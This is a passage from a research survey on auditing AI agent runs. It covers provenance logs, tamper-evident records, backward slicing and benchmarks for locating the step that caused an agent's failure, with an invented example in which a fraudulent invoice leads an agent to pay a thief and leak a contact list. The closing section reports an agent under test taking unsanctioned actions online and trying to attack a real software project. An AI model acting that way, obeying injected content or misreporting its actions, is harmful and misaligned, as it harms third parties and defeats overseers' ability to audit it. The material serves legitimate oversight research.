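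Suppose a company lists payments and emails as endpoints but forgets file uploads. In the invoice run, the contact list could carry the highest confidentiality label all the way to step 11, and the upload would still go ahead because no rule applied there. The list of endpoints is in effect a list of audit questions, so a harm that nobody thought to include goes unchecked even if the labels are tracked accurately.

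Some harms never reach an endpoint. An injection that makes an agent summarise an email wrongly involves no dangerous tool call, and Sequeira and Iqbal place such attacks outside Agent-Sentry's scope. An agent that crashes a charity's website with too many requests may send only public data to a permitted address.

A longer list creates another problem, because the same operation can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three tools that all run a system command. The first passes on whatever the agent supplies, the second replaces it with a fixed command, and the third includes a check against a list of allowed commands. Cui's software searched the source code of 67 agent projects and found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that outside input could reach 41% of them, and signs of a safeguard around 13%. This context helps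 to sort the operations, but the search still begins with a list, so it can't find a danger missing from that list.

If the system saves its labels after each check, later auditors can reuse them. For example, a company can add uploads to its list next year and check old runs again without reconstructing the labels from the text.

### Who could have changed the record

All of this assumes the record is trustworthy. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a test of agent safety, on the principle that evidence should come from channels the agent can't manipulate or anticipate. The harness and the simulated services around it log every tool call, file or record the agent opens, message between agents, and change of state. They also save a snapshot of the environment before and after the run. The audit rules stay hidden until the run is over.

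This protects against an agent that misreports what it did, because its own reports are not the evidence, but it doesn't remove the need for questions. The 210 tasks come with 11,586 entries on which tools each agent may use and 3,094 rules about files and other resources, all written in advance. Real companies are unlikely to write about 55 tool entries for every task. They can more easily copy the logging, by collecting records from the email server, the bank and the file store as well as from the agent.

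The company that runs the agent may also have a reason to alter the log, since it could face a lawsuit over the stolen payment, and it usually holds the only copy. One remedy is a tamper-evident log, in which later changes leave a trace. For example, each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, with the latest code held by an outsider. If anyone edits an old entry, the codes no longer match.

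Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no reports of tamper-evident records among the agent systems they tabulated, though their survey is a curated selection and such systems may exist outside it. They suggest protecting just the structure of a record (its nodes, arrows and order), which could expose deletions without revealing private content. A protected log can still contain an arrow that was wrong when it was recorded, because protection shows only that nobody changed the log afterward.

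There is also little evidence about how complete or accurate these records are. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory and messages to actions and repairs. The figures for Agent-Sentry, CaMeL and AgentArmor measure how well these systems stop attacks. A system can block an attack even if its graph is partly wrong, or miss one even if its graph is correct, so these figures are weak evidence about whether an auditor could rely on the graph's arrows.

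Better tests will be hard to build. Nobody can count the entries missing from a log by reading it, so researchers would need a second system that records everything for comparison. Careful people can also disagree about the right graph for a single run, such as whether a document the agent read but did not need counts as a dependency.

### What to keep when the questions are unknown

A company can think of a new audit question years after a run, but it can't go back and record what it failed to keep. This is a reason to prioritize material that nobody can recreate. An auditor with the full text of prompts and tool results can later infer the links between steps and judge whether the evidence supports the agent's claims. But the web pages and supplier list that the agent read may have changed since the run, and replaying it requires the same model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

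For the invoice run, this means keeping the invoices as the agent saw them, with their senders' addresses, the supplier list as it stood that day, the exact prompts and responses, the model version, and every tool call with its full arguments. A ledger, meaning a short factual account of the run, can make these records easier to search, but it can't restore a detail that neither it nor the log contains.

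Keeping a full log creates a privacy risk as well as a storage cost. The log of this run would hold bank details and a copy of the contact list that the agent leaked, so it could cause a second leak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend encryption, access limits and rules on how long to keep data. Encryption and access limits preserve the evidence for a later auditor, but deletion removes it permanently. If the entry for step 11 records only that an upload succeeded, an auditor may never learn which site received the contact list, and so may be unable to get it taken down.

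## How does tracing backward from an outcome work?

An auditor with a provenance graph can start at a bad outcome, follow the arrows backward, and read only the steps they lead to. Those steps, called a backward slice, are the ones that could have influenced the outcome. The method comes from debugging, where a programmer sees a wrong number on the screen and wants to know which lines of a long program could have produced it.

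### Slicing a program

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) described how software could do the backward tracing that experienced programmers already did in their heads. The programmer picks a line of the program and one or more variables, together called the slicing criterion. The software then deletes lines from the program to make a slice, a shorter program in which those variables still have the same values at that line.

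This small program is adapted from one of Weiser's examples:

```
1  read x and y
2  total = 0
3  sum = 0
4  if x is greater than 1
5      then total = x times y
6      else sum = y
7  print total and sum
```

Suppose the programmer wants to know what could affect `total` at line 7. The slice keeps lines 1, 2, 4 and 5 and drops lines 3 and 6, which affect only `sum`. Two kinds of dependence determine what stays:

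- **Data dependence:** a line uses a value that another line set. Line 5 depends on line 1 for x and y.
- **Control dependence:** a line decides whether another line runs. Line 5 depends on line 4, because it runs only if x is greater than 1.

Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the smallest possible slice of every program. Slicing software therefore keeps lines that might not matter. Slices can also overlap heavily. This happened when Weiser sliced 19 compilers written by students, because the parts of a compiler are closely connected.

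Weiser's slices are static, meaning they cover every input the program might receive. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) contrasts them with dynamic slices, which Bogdan Korel and Janusz Laski introduced in 1988. A dynamic slice covers only what happened in one run. If x is 3 and y is 4, line 5 sets `total` to 12 and overwrites the zero from line 2, so the dynamic slice leaves out line 2.

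A backward slice of an agent's log is a dynamic slice, because the log records a single run. In 1990 Hiralal Agrawal and Joseph Horgan computed dynamic slices from a graph with a separate node for each time a line runs. Separate nodes matter when a program runs the same line a hundred times and only one of those times affects the result. A graph of an agent's log also needs a separate node for each tool call, because an agent may call one tool dozens of times for different reasons.

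### The invoice run, traced backward

The basic algorithm is short:

1. Put the outcome in the slice.
2. Add every step that something in the slice depends on.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.

If $S_k$ is the slice after $k$ rounds, then

$$S_0 = \{\text{outcome}\}, \qquad S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{m : \text{some step in } S_k \text{ depends on } m\}$$

and the algorithm stops when $S_{k+1} = S_k$. It always stops, because a run has a limited number of steps and every round except the last adds at least one.

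In the invented invoice run, the auditor starts from the payment to the thief's account at step 9. Following data dependences alone gives this slice:

| Round | Step added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | This is the payment in question |
| 1 | 5 | Invoice C supplied the account number and the amount |
| 2 | 2 | The inbox search found invoice C |
| 3 | 1 | The user's request told the agent what to search for |
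| 4 | None | Nothing comes before the request |

The auditor reads four of the twelve steps and learns how the thief's account number reached the payment. But the slice leaves out the best evidence of the fraud, the supplier list at step 6, because the agent did not use it.

Control dependence is harder to establish for an agent than for a program. In the program above, a reader can see from line 4 exactly what it tests and which lines it controls. In an agent run, anything in the history could have affected the model's choice. For example, the agent might have paid C without checking because the payments to A and B had gone smoothly.

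A cautious auditor could assume that every decision by the model depends on everything before it. The slice from step 9 would then contain steps 1 to 9. It would include the supplier list, but the auditor would have to read nine steps instead of four. If the bad outcome were at the end of the run, the slice would be the entire run and would save no reading.

Neither slice contains the export and upload of the contact list at steps 10 and 11, because they came after the payment. Starting from a later outcome may not reveal both steps. If the auditor traced data dependences back from the email to Dana at step 12, they would find the export, which supplied Dana's address, but not the upload, because no later step used anything it produced.

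The auditor could find the upload with a forward slice, which follows the arrows the other way to see what a step affected. A forward slice from step 10 would show that the contact list went to both the public site and the email. But to start there, the auditor would already need a reason to worry about where the list went.

### BackTracker and dependency explosion

Computer security investigators have been tracing attacks backward for more than two decades. In 2003 Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan introduced BackTracker, a tool that traces a break-in back to the point where the attacker entered. It logs events in which one program or file affects another, such as a program starting a second program or writing to a file.

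The investigator gives BackTracker a detection point, such as a system file that someone has altered. BackTracker then builds a graph from that point by reading the log from the latest event to the earliest. Whenever an event could have affected something already in the graph, BackTracker adds the source of that event. It also uses timing to rule out false links, since a program that read a file at 10:00 can't depend on what another program wrote there at 10:05.

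King and Chen tested the tool on a deliberately vulnerable computer that they had set up to attract attackers. In one attack, BackTracker reduced a day's log to a small diagram in two stages:

| Stage | Programs, files and other objects | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 155,344 | 1,204,166 |
| Everything that could have affected the altered file | 5,281 | 9,825 |
| After filtering | 24 | 28 |

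The final diagram showed that the attacker had entered through the web server and downloaded a malicious program. One of the researchers later found the program and ran it out of curiosity, which altered the system file.

Backward tracing alone removed more than 99% of the events, but the remaining 9,825 were still too many for a person to analyse easily. Some of them came from files that almost every session touches. For example, each login read and wrote a shared login record, so every login appeared to depend on all the earlier ones. BackTracker's filters ignored several such files and hid others that programs had only read. King and Chen warned that ignoring a file can also remove a vital link in the attack.

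A long-running program creates a similar problem, which security researchers call dependency explosion. BackTracker treats a running program as a single object, so if a web server handles 10,000 requests and then writes a suspicious file, the file appears to depend on all 10,000. Some later tools reduce the problem by splitting the server's activity into units, such as one for each request. Others track individual pieces of data inside the program, or explore rare events before common ones.

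An agent's language model resembles the long-running server because each call takes in everything that has happened so far. The wide slice of the invoice run is a small example of dependency explosion. Splitting an agent's run into separate units is riskier than splitting a web server's work by request, because requests are usually unrelated, while an agent's decision at step 9 may depend on something it read at step 3.

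### When the mistake is something the agent didn't do

A dynamic slice can also miss the cause when an error makes the program skip a line. Suppose line 4 of the small program is wrong and should test whether x is *at least* 1. With x at 1 and y at 4, the program should set `total` to 4, but it skips line 5 and prints 0. The dynamic slice for `total` contains only line 2, which correctly sets `total` to 0. The slice leaves out the faulty test because the test's only effect was to stop line 5 from running.

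Relevant slicing, a technique from the 1990s, handles this case by also including any test that could have changed the value by going the other way. It adds line 4, because line 5 would then have set `total`, and line 1, because it supplied `x`. The software needs the program's text to determine what the skipped line would have done.

The agent in the invoice run made a similar omission when it didn't compare the account number on invoice C with the one on the supplier list. But relevant slicing has no fixed set of alternatives to consider here, because no text lists the actions the model could have taken. It might have compared the numbers, asked the user, phoned the supplier or done something else.

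Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *PIVOT* with a system that repairs an agent's failed runs. The system works backward from an unmet requirement to the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, and redoes the run from there. It helped less on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that require web searches and other tools. Most failures there occurred because the agent had never retrieved the evidence it needed. Those runs contained no unsupported step to go back to, and repeating the search with the same tools returned the same results.

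An auditor can find an omission by writing down what should have happened. If a rule requires the agent to check every new account number against the supplier list before paying, the payment at step 9 breaks the rule because the agent skipped that check. This method catches only omissions that somebody anticipated.

### Deciding which arrows to follow

Because the narrow slice can leave out something important and the wide slice can include almost everything, recent methods for agents are designed to find a set of dependences between these extremes. They use evidence from the log, the agent's source code or a language model's judgement.

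#### GRADE: shared files and identifiers

Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, labels each arrow by the evidence for it. An arrow is *observed* if the log shows the access behind it, such as two steps touching the same file or database row. It is *declared* if the developers added extra logging to record it, and *inferred* if it rests on an assumption. The weakest assumption is that each step used every earlier step. For a run of $n$ steps, this produces

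$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

arrows, or 66 for the twelve-step invoice run. Such a graph contains no information beyond the number of steps.

Zhao used simple rules to recover observed arrows from six collections of agent runs. For file and web tasks, a step depends on the most recent earlier step that used the same file or other resource. In one customer-service collection, a step depends on the most recent earlier step that produced an identifier the later step uses. Under that rule, the payment to C would depend on the step that read invoice C, because that step produced the account number. In the typical run of each collection, the observed arrows numbered only 0.1% to 1.8% of those in the full-history graph.

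These graphs are small enough to be useful, but they may not contain the right arrows. An observed arrow shows that two steps used the same resource, but the later step may not have relied on the earlier one. Zhao tested the graphs indirectly, by checking whether they helped predict which runs had failed. Zhao measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance.

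Compared with a simple predictor based on the size of the run, the graphs raised this probability by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142 on three collections and did not help on the other three. Zhao then rewired the arrows so that each step depended on as many earlier steps as before, but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real arrows did not clearly outperform the rewired ones on any collection.

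This result doesn't support the idea that the arrows point to the right steps, but it doesn't show that they are wrong either. The predictor used only four summary figures for each graph, such as the length of the longest chain, and rewiring couldn't change two of them. A direct test would compare the arrows with labels of what each step relied on, but Zhao notes that no collection of agent runs has such labels at scale.

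#### STRACE: the agent's source code

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, look for dependences in the code that runs the agent. Their system, STRACE, improves agents made of several modules, such as a planner and a program that runs code. It works in four stages:

1. A language model reads the agent's source code. It lists the modules, which ones use the output of others, and which ones decide whether others run.
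2. STRACE groups the failed runs by their pattern of errors and picks a few from each group.
3. In each chosen run, it starts where the error surfaced and follows the dependences backward, dropping every step that could not have contributed.
4. A language model reads the slice, identifies the module where the run first went wrong, and adds a general rule to that module's instructions.

On VeruSAGE-Bench, where agents prove that Rust programs are correct, STRACE raised the success rate from 42.5% to 58.5%. In 12 of 25 representative failures, tracing backward shifted the blame from the module where the error surfaced to an earlier one. In one of the failures, a repair module repeated itself until time ran out, but the original mistake was made by an earlier module, which had sent it the wrong kind of task.

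Chang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRACE | 56% | $2.96 |
| Reads full runs instead of slices | 54% | $5.93 |
| Reads only the module where the error surfaced | 54% | $2.88 |
| Does not select representative runs | 46% | $8.45 |
| Has no dependency graph | 48% | $5.10 |

Slicing cut the cost in half compared with reading full runs, but it raised the success rate by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Choosing which runs to read made a larger difference. These figures measure how well the improved agent performed, so they are only indirect evidence that STRACE identified the true causes of the failures.

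The method needs access to the agent's code, which an outside auditor may not have. It also suits agents with several distinct modules better than the office agent in the invoice run, which runs one model in a loop. An auditor who relied on the code for that loop would probably get the wide slice again.

#### FALAT: a language model's judgement

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive step in failed runs by teams of agents, which is the earliest step whose correction would have produced the right outcome. It uses a language model to judge the dependences between steps from the log.

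The model first writes down how the task should go and what could go wrong, based on the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. At this stage it does not see the steps in between, so that the agents' own flawed reasoning can't mislead it. It then summarises the log in sections, picks out suspicious steps, and labels the relation between each earlier and later one:

| Relation | What FALAT does |
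|---|---|
| The later step builds on the earlier one | Moves the blame back if the earlier step was wrong |
| The later step repeats the earlier one | Drops the repetition |
| The later step does not use the earlier one | Does not pass blame between them |
| The later step introduces or changes an error | Keeps it as a possible cause |
| The later step corrects the earlier one | Drops the earlier step |
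| Nothing later uses the earlier step's output | Drops the earlier step |

If there is separate evidence against a step, FALAT can keep it even when these rules would drop it. FALAT then ranks the remaining steps and keeps the top three. It never reruns the agents, so the model predicts whether correcting each of these steps would have led to the right answer. FALAT picks the earliest step that passes this test, then compares it with the neighbouring steps in case one of them is a better candidate.

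Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people had labelled the decisive step. With the best model for each group, FALAT identified the exact step in 46.0% of the 126 runs by automatically designed teams and 29.1% of the 58 runs by hand-designed teams. The runs by automatically designed teams had at most ten steps. For the harder, hand-designed group, the best result rose to 53.4% when any answer within five steps of the label counted as correct.

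The dependency labels seem to help somewhat. With GPT-5.4-Mini, removing them lowered exact-step accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% in the first group and from 22.2% to 18.8% in the second. But the second drop is only about two runs out of 58.

In the invoice run, FALAT would probably drop the unused supplier list, because no later step used its contents. FALAT's written expectations might still help with the omission, since they can include risks such as skipped verification. If they included checking new bank details, the model could flag the payment at step 9 because the agent hadn't done that check.

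### Replacing a step and running again

A more direct way to test a dependence is counterfactual replay, in which the auditor restores the run to the moment before a step, changes that step, and lets the run continue. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines the effect of an event $e_i$ in a trajectory $\tau$ as

$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing])$$

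where $U$ measures how well the run went and the last term is the same run without the event. If $U$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a failed run that succeeds without the event gives −1.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces steps instead of deleting them. For each step in a failed run, a language model proposes up to three small corrections. CausalFlow tries each one and works out what would have happened afterward. If any correction turns the failure into a success, it treats the step as responsible for the failure. When several corrections work, it chooses the one that changes the least text.

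CausalFlow found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But the software actually reran only the programming tasks, checking the corrected code with tests. For the mathematics, web search and medical questions, a language model predicted or graded the outcome.

On the programming tasks, the reported success rate was 41.2% (201 of 488 failures). This figure is uncertain because Bonagiri and colleagues list 523 passes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, for only 947 problems.

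The model that proposed the corrections also received the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of proposals that worked fell from 63% to 41% on the web search questions and rose slightly on the programming tasks. An auditor of the invoice run may know the right account number, but in many investigations nobody knows what the agent should have done.

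A successful correction also doesn't prove that the corrected step was the original mistake. The auditor could fix the invoice run by sending the payment at step 9 to the old account, or by adding a comparison of the two account numbers at step 6. Either change would prevent the loss, so the auditor can't identify the original mistake from a rerun alone.

### When a rerun misleads

Agents behave partly at random, so a rerun can succeed even if the change made no difference. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

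Randomness can also make an irrelevant early step look important. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of noticing the fraud when it reaches step 9, whatever it did before. An auditor who reruns the agent from different points, without correcting anything, would see this:

| Rerun starts at | Chance that the money is safe |
|---|---|
| Step 3, reading invoice A | 40% |
| Step 6, opening the supplier list | 40% |
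| Step 9, paying C | 40% |
| Step 10, exporting the contacts | 0% |

A rerun from step 3 also gives the agent another chance at step 9, which is the only reason reading invoice A seems to matter as much as the payment. Shah's solution is to find the latest step from which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. Here that is step 9, because by step 10 the money has gone.

A failure may also require two mistakes together, and testing the steps separately can then give each too much or too little blame. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to a third step that had no effect. Shah tested these methods only on small artificial models with known causes, so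 their accuracy on real agents has not been shown.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure luck with a placebo. They rerun the agent from the same point twice over, once with the proposed correction and once with its original action, and compare the results:

$$\text{repair effect} = \text{success rate with the correction} - \text{success rate with the original action}$$

They tested this on 62 failures by agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. When they replayed the agent's original action from a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction. At that rate, three independent reruns would produce at least one lucky success about 62% of the time:

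$$1 - (1 - 0.277)^3 \approx 0.62$$

CausalFlow's rule needs only one success in three attempts. A team that applied such a rule to agents like these without a placebo would therefore blame many steps that did not cause the failure.

One of the 62 failures shows why the comparison matters. The agent had issued a customer's refunds for late deliveries, but its email about them was missing or incomplete. Seven AI models proposed a corrected email at step 43. With that correction, the agent succeeded in all five reruns, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model proposed a different refund at step 42. The agent failed all five reruns with that change but succeeded in three of five with its original action, so the change appears to have made things worse.

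With only five reruns, a difference of one or two successes could be chance. More reruns would reduce this uncertainty, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) cautions that averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift. Suppose the email provider has marked invoice C as fraudulent since the original run. The agent would then see the warning and refuse to pay in every rerun, so adding more reruns would give the same misleading result.

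*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the quality of the reconstruction as a separate question from whether the analysis finds the right step. Canale and Soulis restored their simulated office by repeating every recorded action and checked that each result matched the original exactly before they changed anything.

A real company can't simply repeat the invoice run, because step 9 would send the thief a second payment. To rerun it safely and reliably, the company would need a simulated bank and saved copies of the inbox and supplier list. Without them, the auditor can still trace the payment backward through the log but can't reliably test the result with a rerun.

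## How often does backward tracing find the step that caused a failure?

To score a tracing method, researchers need failed runs in which people have already marked the step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early collection of such runs, the Who&When benchmark, which Rafi and colleagues later used to test FALAT.

### Three ways of reading a failed run

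The 184 failures in Who&When come from 127 teams of agents answering questions that require web searches and other tools. Three experts divided the logs among themselves, discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and checked one another's labels. This took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tried three strategies with GPT-4o. These are the average results from tests with and without the right answer to the agents' question:

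| Strategy | What GPT-4o did | Right agent | Exact step, automatic teams | Exact step, hand-designed team | Tokens per run, hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Read the whole log and named a step | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | Read forward and stopped at the first mistake it saw | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | Picked the half with the mistake, then halved it again | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
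| Random guess | | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% | |

GPT-4o was fairly good at naming the agent at fault when it was given the whole log, but no strategy was much better than guessing at naming the step. For the automatically designed teams, reading the whole log at once was worse than guessing at the step. It came close more often, landing within five steps of the labeled step in 43.1% of the hand-designed team's runs.

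All three strategies got worse as the logs got longer, and accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero in runs of 93 to 130 steps. Simple arithmetic suggests why two of them struggle. A step-by-step reader stops at the first step it thinks is wrong, so it reaches a mistake at step 51 only if it passes 50 harmless steps. If it wrongly objects to 5% of harmless steps, the chance of getting that far is

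$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

Binary search needs seven correct choices in a row to find one step among 128. If each choice is right 80% of the time, the search finds the step in about 21% of runs.

FALAT follows dependences back from the wrong answer, which none of these strategies does. It later found the exact step more often than they did in both groups of runs, but it used newer models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the method.

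### Three audits and an adjudicator

Liang and colleagues built a larger test, SearchAuditBench, by running eight models on five sets of hard search questions and collecting the 1,674 runs that ended in a wrong answer. Annotators discarded 431 of these for reasons such as a flawed question, a damaged log, decisive evidence that never reached the agent, or several errors that were equally to blame. Each of the remaining 1,243 runs has a single main cause that an expert could find in the log. Investigators of real failures can't discard such cases, so they should expect lower accuracy.

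Each run has a label for the critical step (the earliest decision that established the failure). It also has a tolerance span averaging about four messages, a root cause from a list of six, and a suggested repair. Only one researcher labelled each run, so the labels don't measure how often two experts would pick the same step.

The auditor gets the question, the wrong answer and the whole run, but not the right answer or access to the web. Liang and colleagues' own system, SearchAuditor, gives this material to one model three times with different instructions:

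1. The *holistic audit* diagnoses the run without a set procedure.
2. The *backward audit* splits the question into conditions that the answer must meet. It traces each unsupported condition back to the earliest decision where the agent committed itself without checking.
3. The *forward audit* drafts a short plan for answering the question. It then goes through the agent's decisions in order, looking for the first one that set the run on the path to failure.

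Suppose a question asks for a bridge that opened before 1900, and the agent names one from 1910. The backward audit starts from the unmet date condition and works back to the step where the agent accepted that bridge. The forward audit starts by listing the date as something the agent must check, then looks for the first decision that skips the check.

Another call to the same model, the adjudicator, then reads the three reports, the run, an outline of it, and the messages around each proposed step. It can accept one audit's finding over the other two if the evidence is better, rather than taking a majority vote. A final call writes the repair.

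The backward audit saves no reading, because the model receives the entire run and only its reasoning goes backward. This differs from the slicing methods in the previous section, where an auditor follows dependences to avoid reading most of the log.

With GPT-5.5 as the model, SearchAuditor named the exact step in 44.9% of runs, compared with 39.0% for the best alternative. Liang and colleagues measured time and input tokens on a sample of 100 runs:

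| Method | Exact step | Within tolerance span | Passed every test | Seconds per run | Input tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 38.3% | 51.9% | 26.6% | 39 | 68,900 |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 45.5% | 21.5% | 326 | 858,800 |
| Binary search | 39.0% | 51.3% | 24.5% | 133 | 203,300 |
| AgentRx, which checks for broken constraints | 36.9% | 51.0% | 17.7% | 95 | 79,700 |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 58.7% | 32.3% | 214 | 275,600 |

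An auditor passed every test only if it placed the step within the tolerance span, named the right cause and wrote a repair that met all of the experts' requirements. SearchAuditor did so in fewer than a third of runs. When it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8, it was about four points ahead of its best rival at finding the exact step.

SearchAuditor used four times as many input tokens as a single reading of the run. It found the exact step in 6.6 more runs per hundred, using about 3.1 million extra input tokens for each additional step found. This may be worthwhile for a serious incident but not for every failed search.

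Step-by-step reading was the best method for finding the exact step in Who&When but the worst on this benchmark, where it used more than 12 times as many tokens as reading the whole log at once. Newer models may be better at reading a long log all at once, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and labels.

### What the backward audit adds

To see how much each audit contributed, Liang and colleagues removed the backward audit, the forward audit or both on a random sample of 300 runs. They replaced each missing audit with another holistic one, so the number of model calls stayed the same. The share of runs in which GPT-5.5 named the exact step was:

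| | Without the forward audit | With the forward audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the backward audit** | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| **With the backward audit** | 45.0% | 49.0% |

The backward audit seemed to help only when combined with the forward one, and even then it raised accuracy by just 1.3 percentage points, or four runs out of 300. That gain could be due to chance. If the versions with and without the backward audit differed on only those four runs, and neither were really better, all four would still favour the same version one time in eight.

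Using both directions raised accuracy from 46.0% to 49.0%, a gain of nine runs. This fits the idea that the two directions catch different mistakes, but the gain is too small to establish it. When Liang and colleagues kept all three audits but replaced the adjudicator with fixed voting rules, accuracy fell to 44.3%. Weighing the audits' disagreements against the log may therefore matter at least as much as auditing in different directions.

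The backward audit made more difference to the overall result than to locating the step where a failure began. Removing it lowered the share of runs that passed every test from 31.7% to 27.7%, while removing the forward audit lowered it to 24.7%. An auditor may therefore learn more from backward reasoning about what went wrong and how to fix it than about exactly where it began.

The labels may favour methods that resemble the annotators' own process. The forward audit looks for the earliest step that established the failure, which is also how the annotators defined the critical step. The annotators were instructed to trace the wrong answer backward and then read forward to the first harmful commitment. SearchAuditor also traces backward and reads forward, so some of its advantage may come from imitating how they made the labels.

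Every version included at least one holistic audit with access to the whole run, so the experiment can't show how often backward tracing finds the critical step by itself, or how much accuracy an auditor would lose by reading only a slice of the run.

The data do show that a cruder shortcut, reading only the end of a run, is risky. The critical step was in the final third of the run in 45.9% of cases, so an auditor who read only that part would miss it more than half the time. The agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the critical step. In 22.8% of the runs, the main error was that the agent never looked for the decisive evidence, so those runs have no faulty source to trace back to.

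Liang and colleagues also tested the diagnoses in a way that didn't depend on anyone's labels. They took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 on a separate set of questions and gave the agent another chance:

| Second attempt | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|
| Start again from the beginning | 9.4% |
| Resume at SearchAuditor's critical step, with advice to reconsider carefully | 5.6% |
| Resume at the same step, with SearchAuditor's repair | 17.4% |

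Starting again shows how often the agent succeeds by luck alone, much like the placebo in ReplayRCA. SearchAuditor's repairs fixed nearly twice as many failures as starting again did. But returning to the supposed critical step with only general advice worked less well than starting again, probably because the agent still had its earlier flawed reasoning in its context. Identifying where a run went wrong therefore helped the agent little unless it also knew what to change.

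### When nobody has said that the run failed

The auditors in Who&When and SearchAuditBench all knew that the run had failed, so they only had to choose the step that caused it, not decide whether anything had gone wrong. The company in the invoice run would also know about a failure once supplier C complained, but it would have no such warning about the leaked contact list.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors that first had to decide whether anything was wrong. Its 596 runs involve no attacker, and in the risky ones the agent makes a mistake on its own, such as transferring money without confirming the account. The main test used 536 artificial runs, 400 risky and 136 safe. The researchers made each risky run by taking a safe one and inserting one to three risky steps with a model's help. They kept only runs that all three human reviewers accepted.

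Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model at this first task, judged 84.5% of the runs correctly, only about 10 points more than the 74.6% an auditor would have scored by calling every run risky. Claude's published scores imply that it caught 350 of the 400 risky runs (a recall of 87.5%) and wrongly flagged 33 of the 136 safe ones (a false-positive rate of about 24%).

These error rates would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most runs are harmless. If 20 runs in 10,000 were harmful, an auditor with the same rates would catch 17 or 18 of them but also flag about 2,400 harmless runs. Anyone who then traced the cause of each flagged run would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

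Locating the risky steps was harder still. Wang, Hou and colleagues accepted any answer within three steps of the label and scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Both measures count steps here, so precision is the share of named steps that were actually risky. The best model scored 59.4 out of 100 at locating risky steps, and people scored 89.6. When auditors also had to identify the type of mistake from a list of twelve, the best model in the main test scored 36.7 and people scored 73.2.

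The models also did much worse when they couldn't see what happened next. Wang, Hou and colleagues cut off each risky run just after its first risky action and mixed these with shortened safe runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores imply that it caught only 40% of the risky runs. The drop may come partly from removing later risky steps, but it also suggests that the model often recognised a mistake by its consequences.

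An audit that starts from failed runs also misses runs that passed when they should not have. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for flaws in test tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or faulty grading. The model flagged major flaws in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, using only the task files.

On eight benchmarks, Claude also read the logs and test results from agents' attempts at the tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues worried that Claude might blame the task whenever an agent failed, so they compared its flags with the test results. Claude had flagged major flaws in tasks that agents passed as well as in tasks they failed. Human reviewers sampled 25 major flaws from one of these log-based audits and fully confirmed 23.

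In one task, an agent has to list three researchers, but the grading program checks only two of the names. An agent can pass with a wrong third name, and an auditor who opens only failed runs will never see the error. Faulty grading can also mark good work as failed. One question asks where a Fra Angelico fresco was meant to hang, and the answer key has "royal palace", although the artist painted it for a convent. An auditor told that the agent failed this question would look for a mistake the agent didn't make.

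### A real investigation that began with the outcome

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to trace a real incident in July 2026. It was testing agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign of trouble came on 28 July, when the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The investigation of the agents followed.

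AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical report, as quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real open-source software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. Its attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and examines the main run in depth before turning to the other eight.

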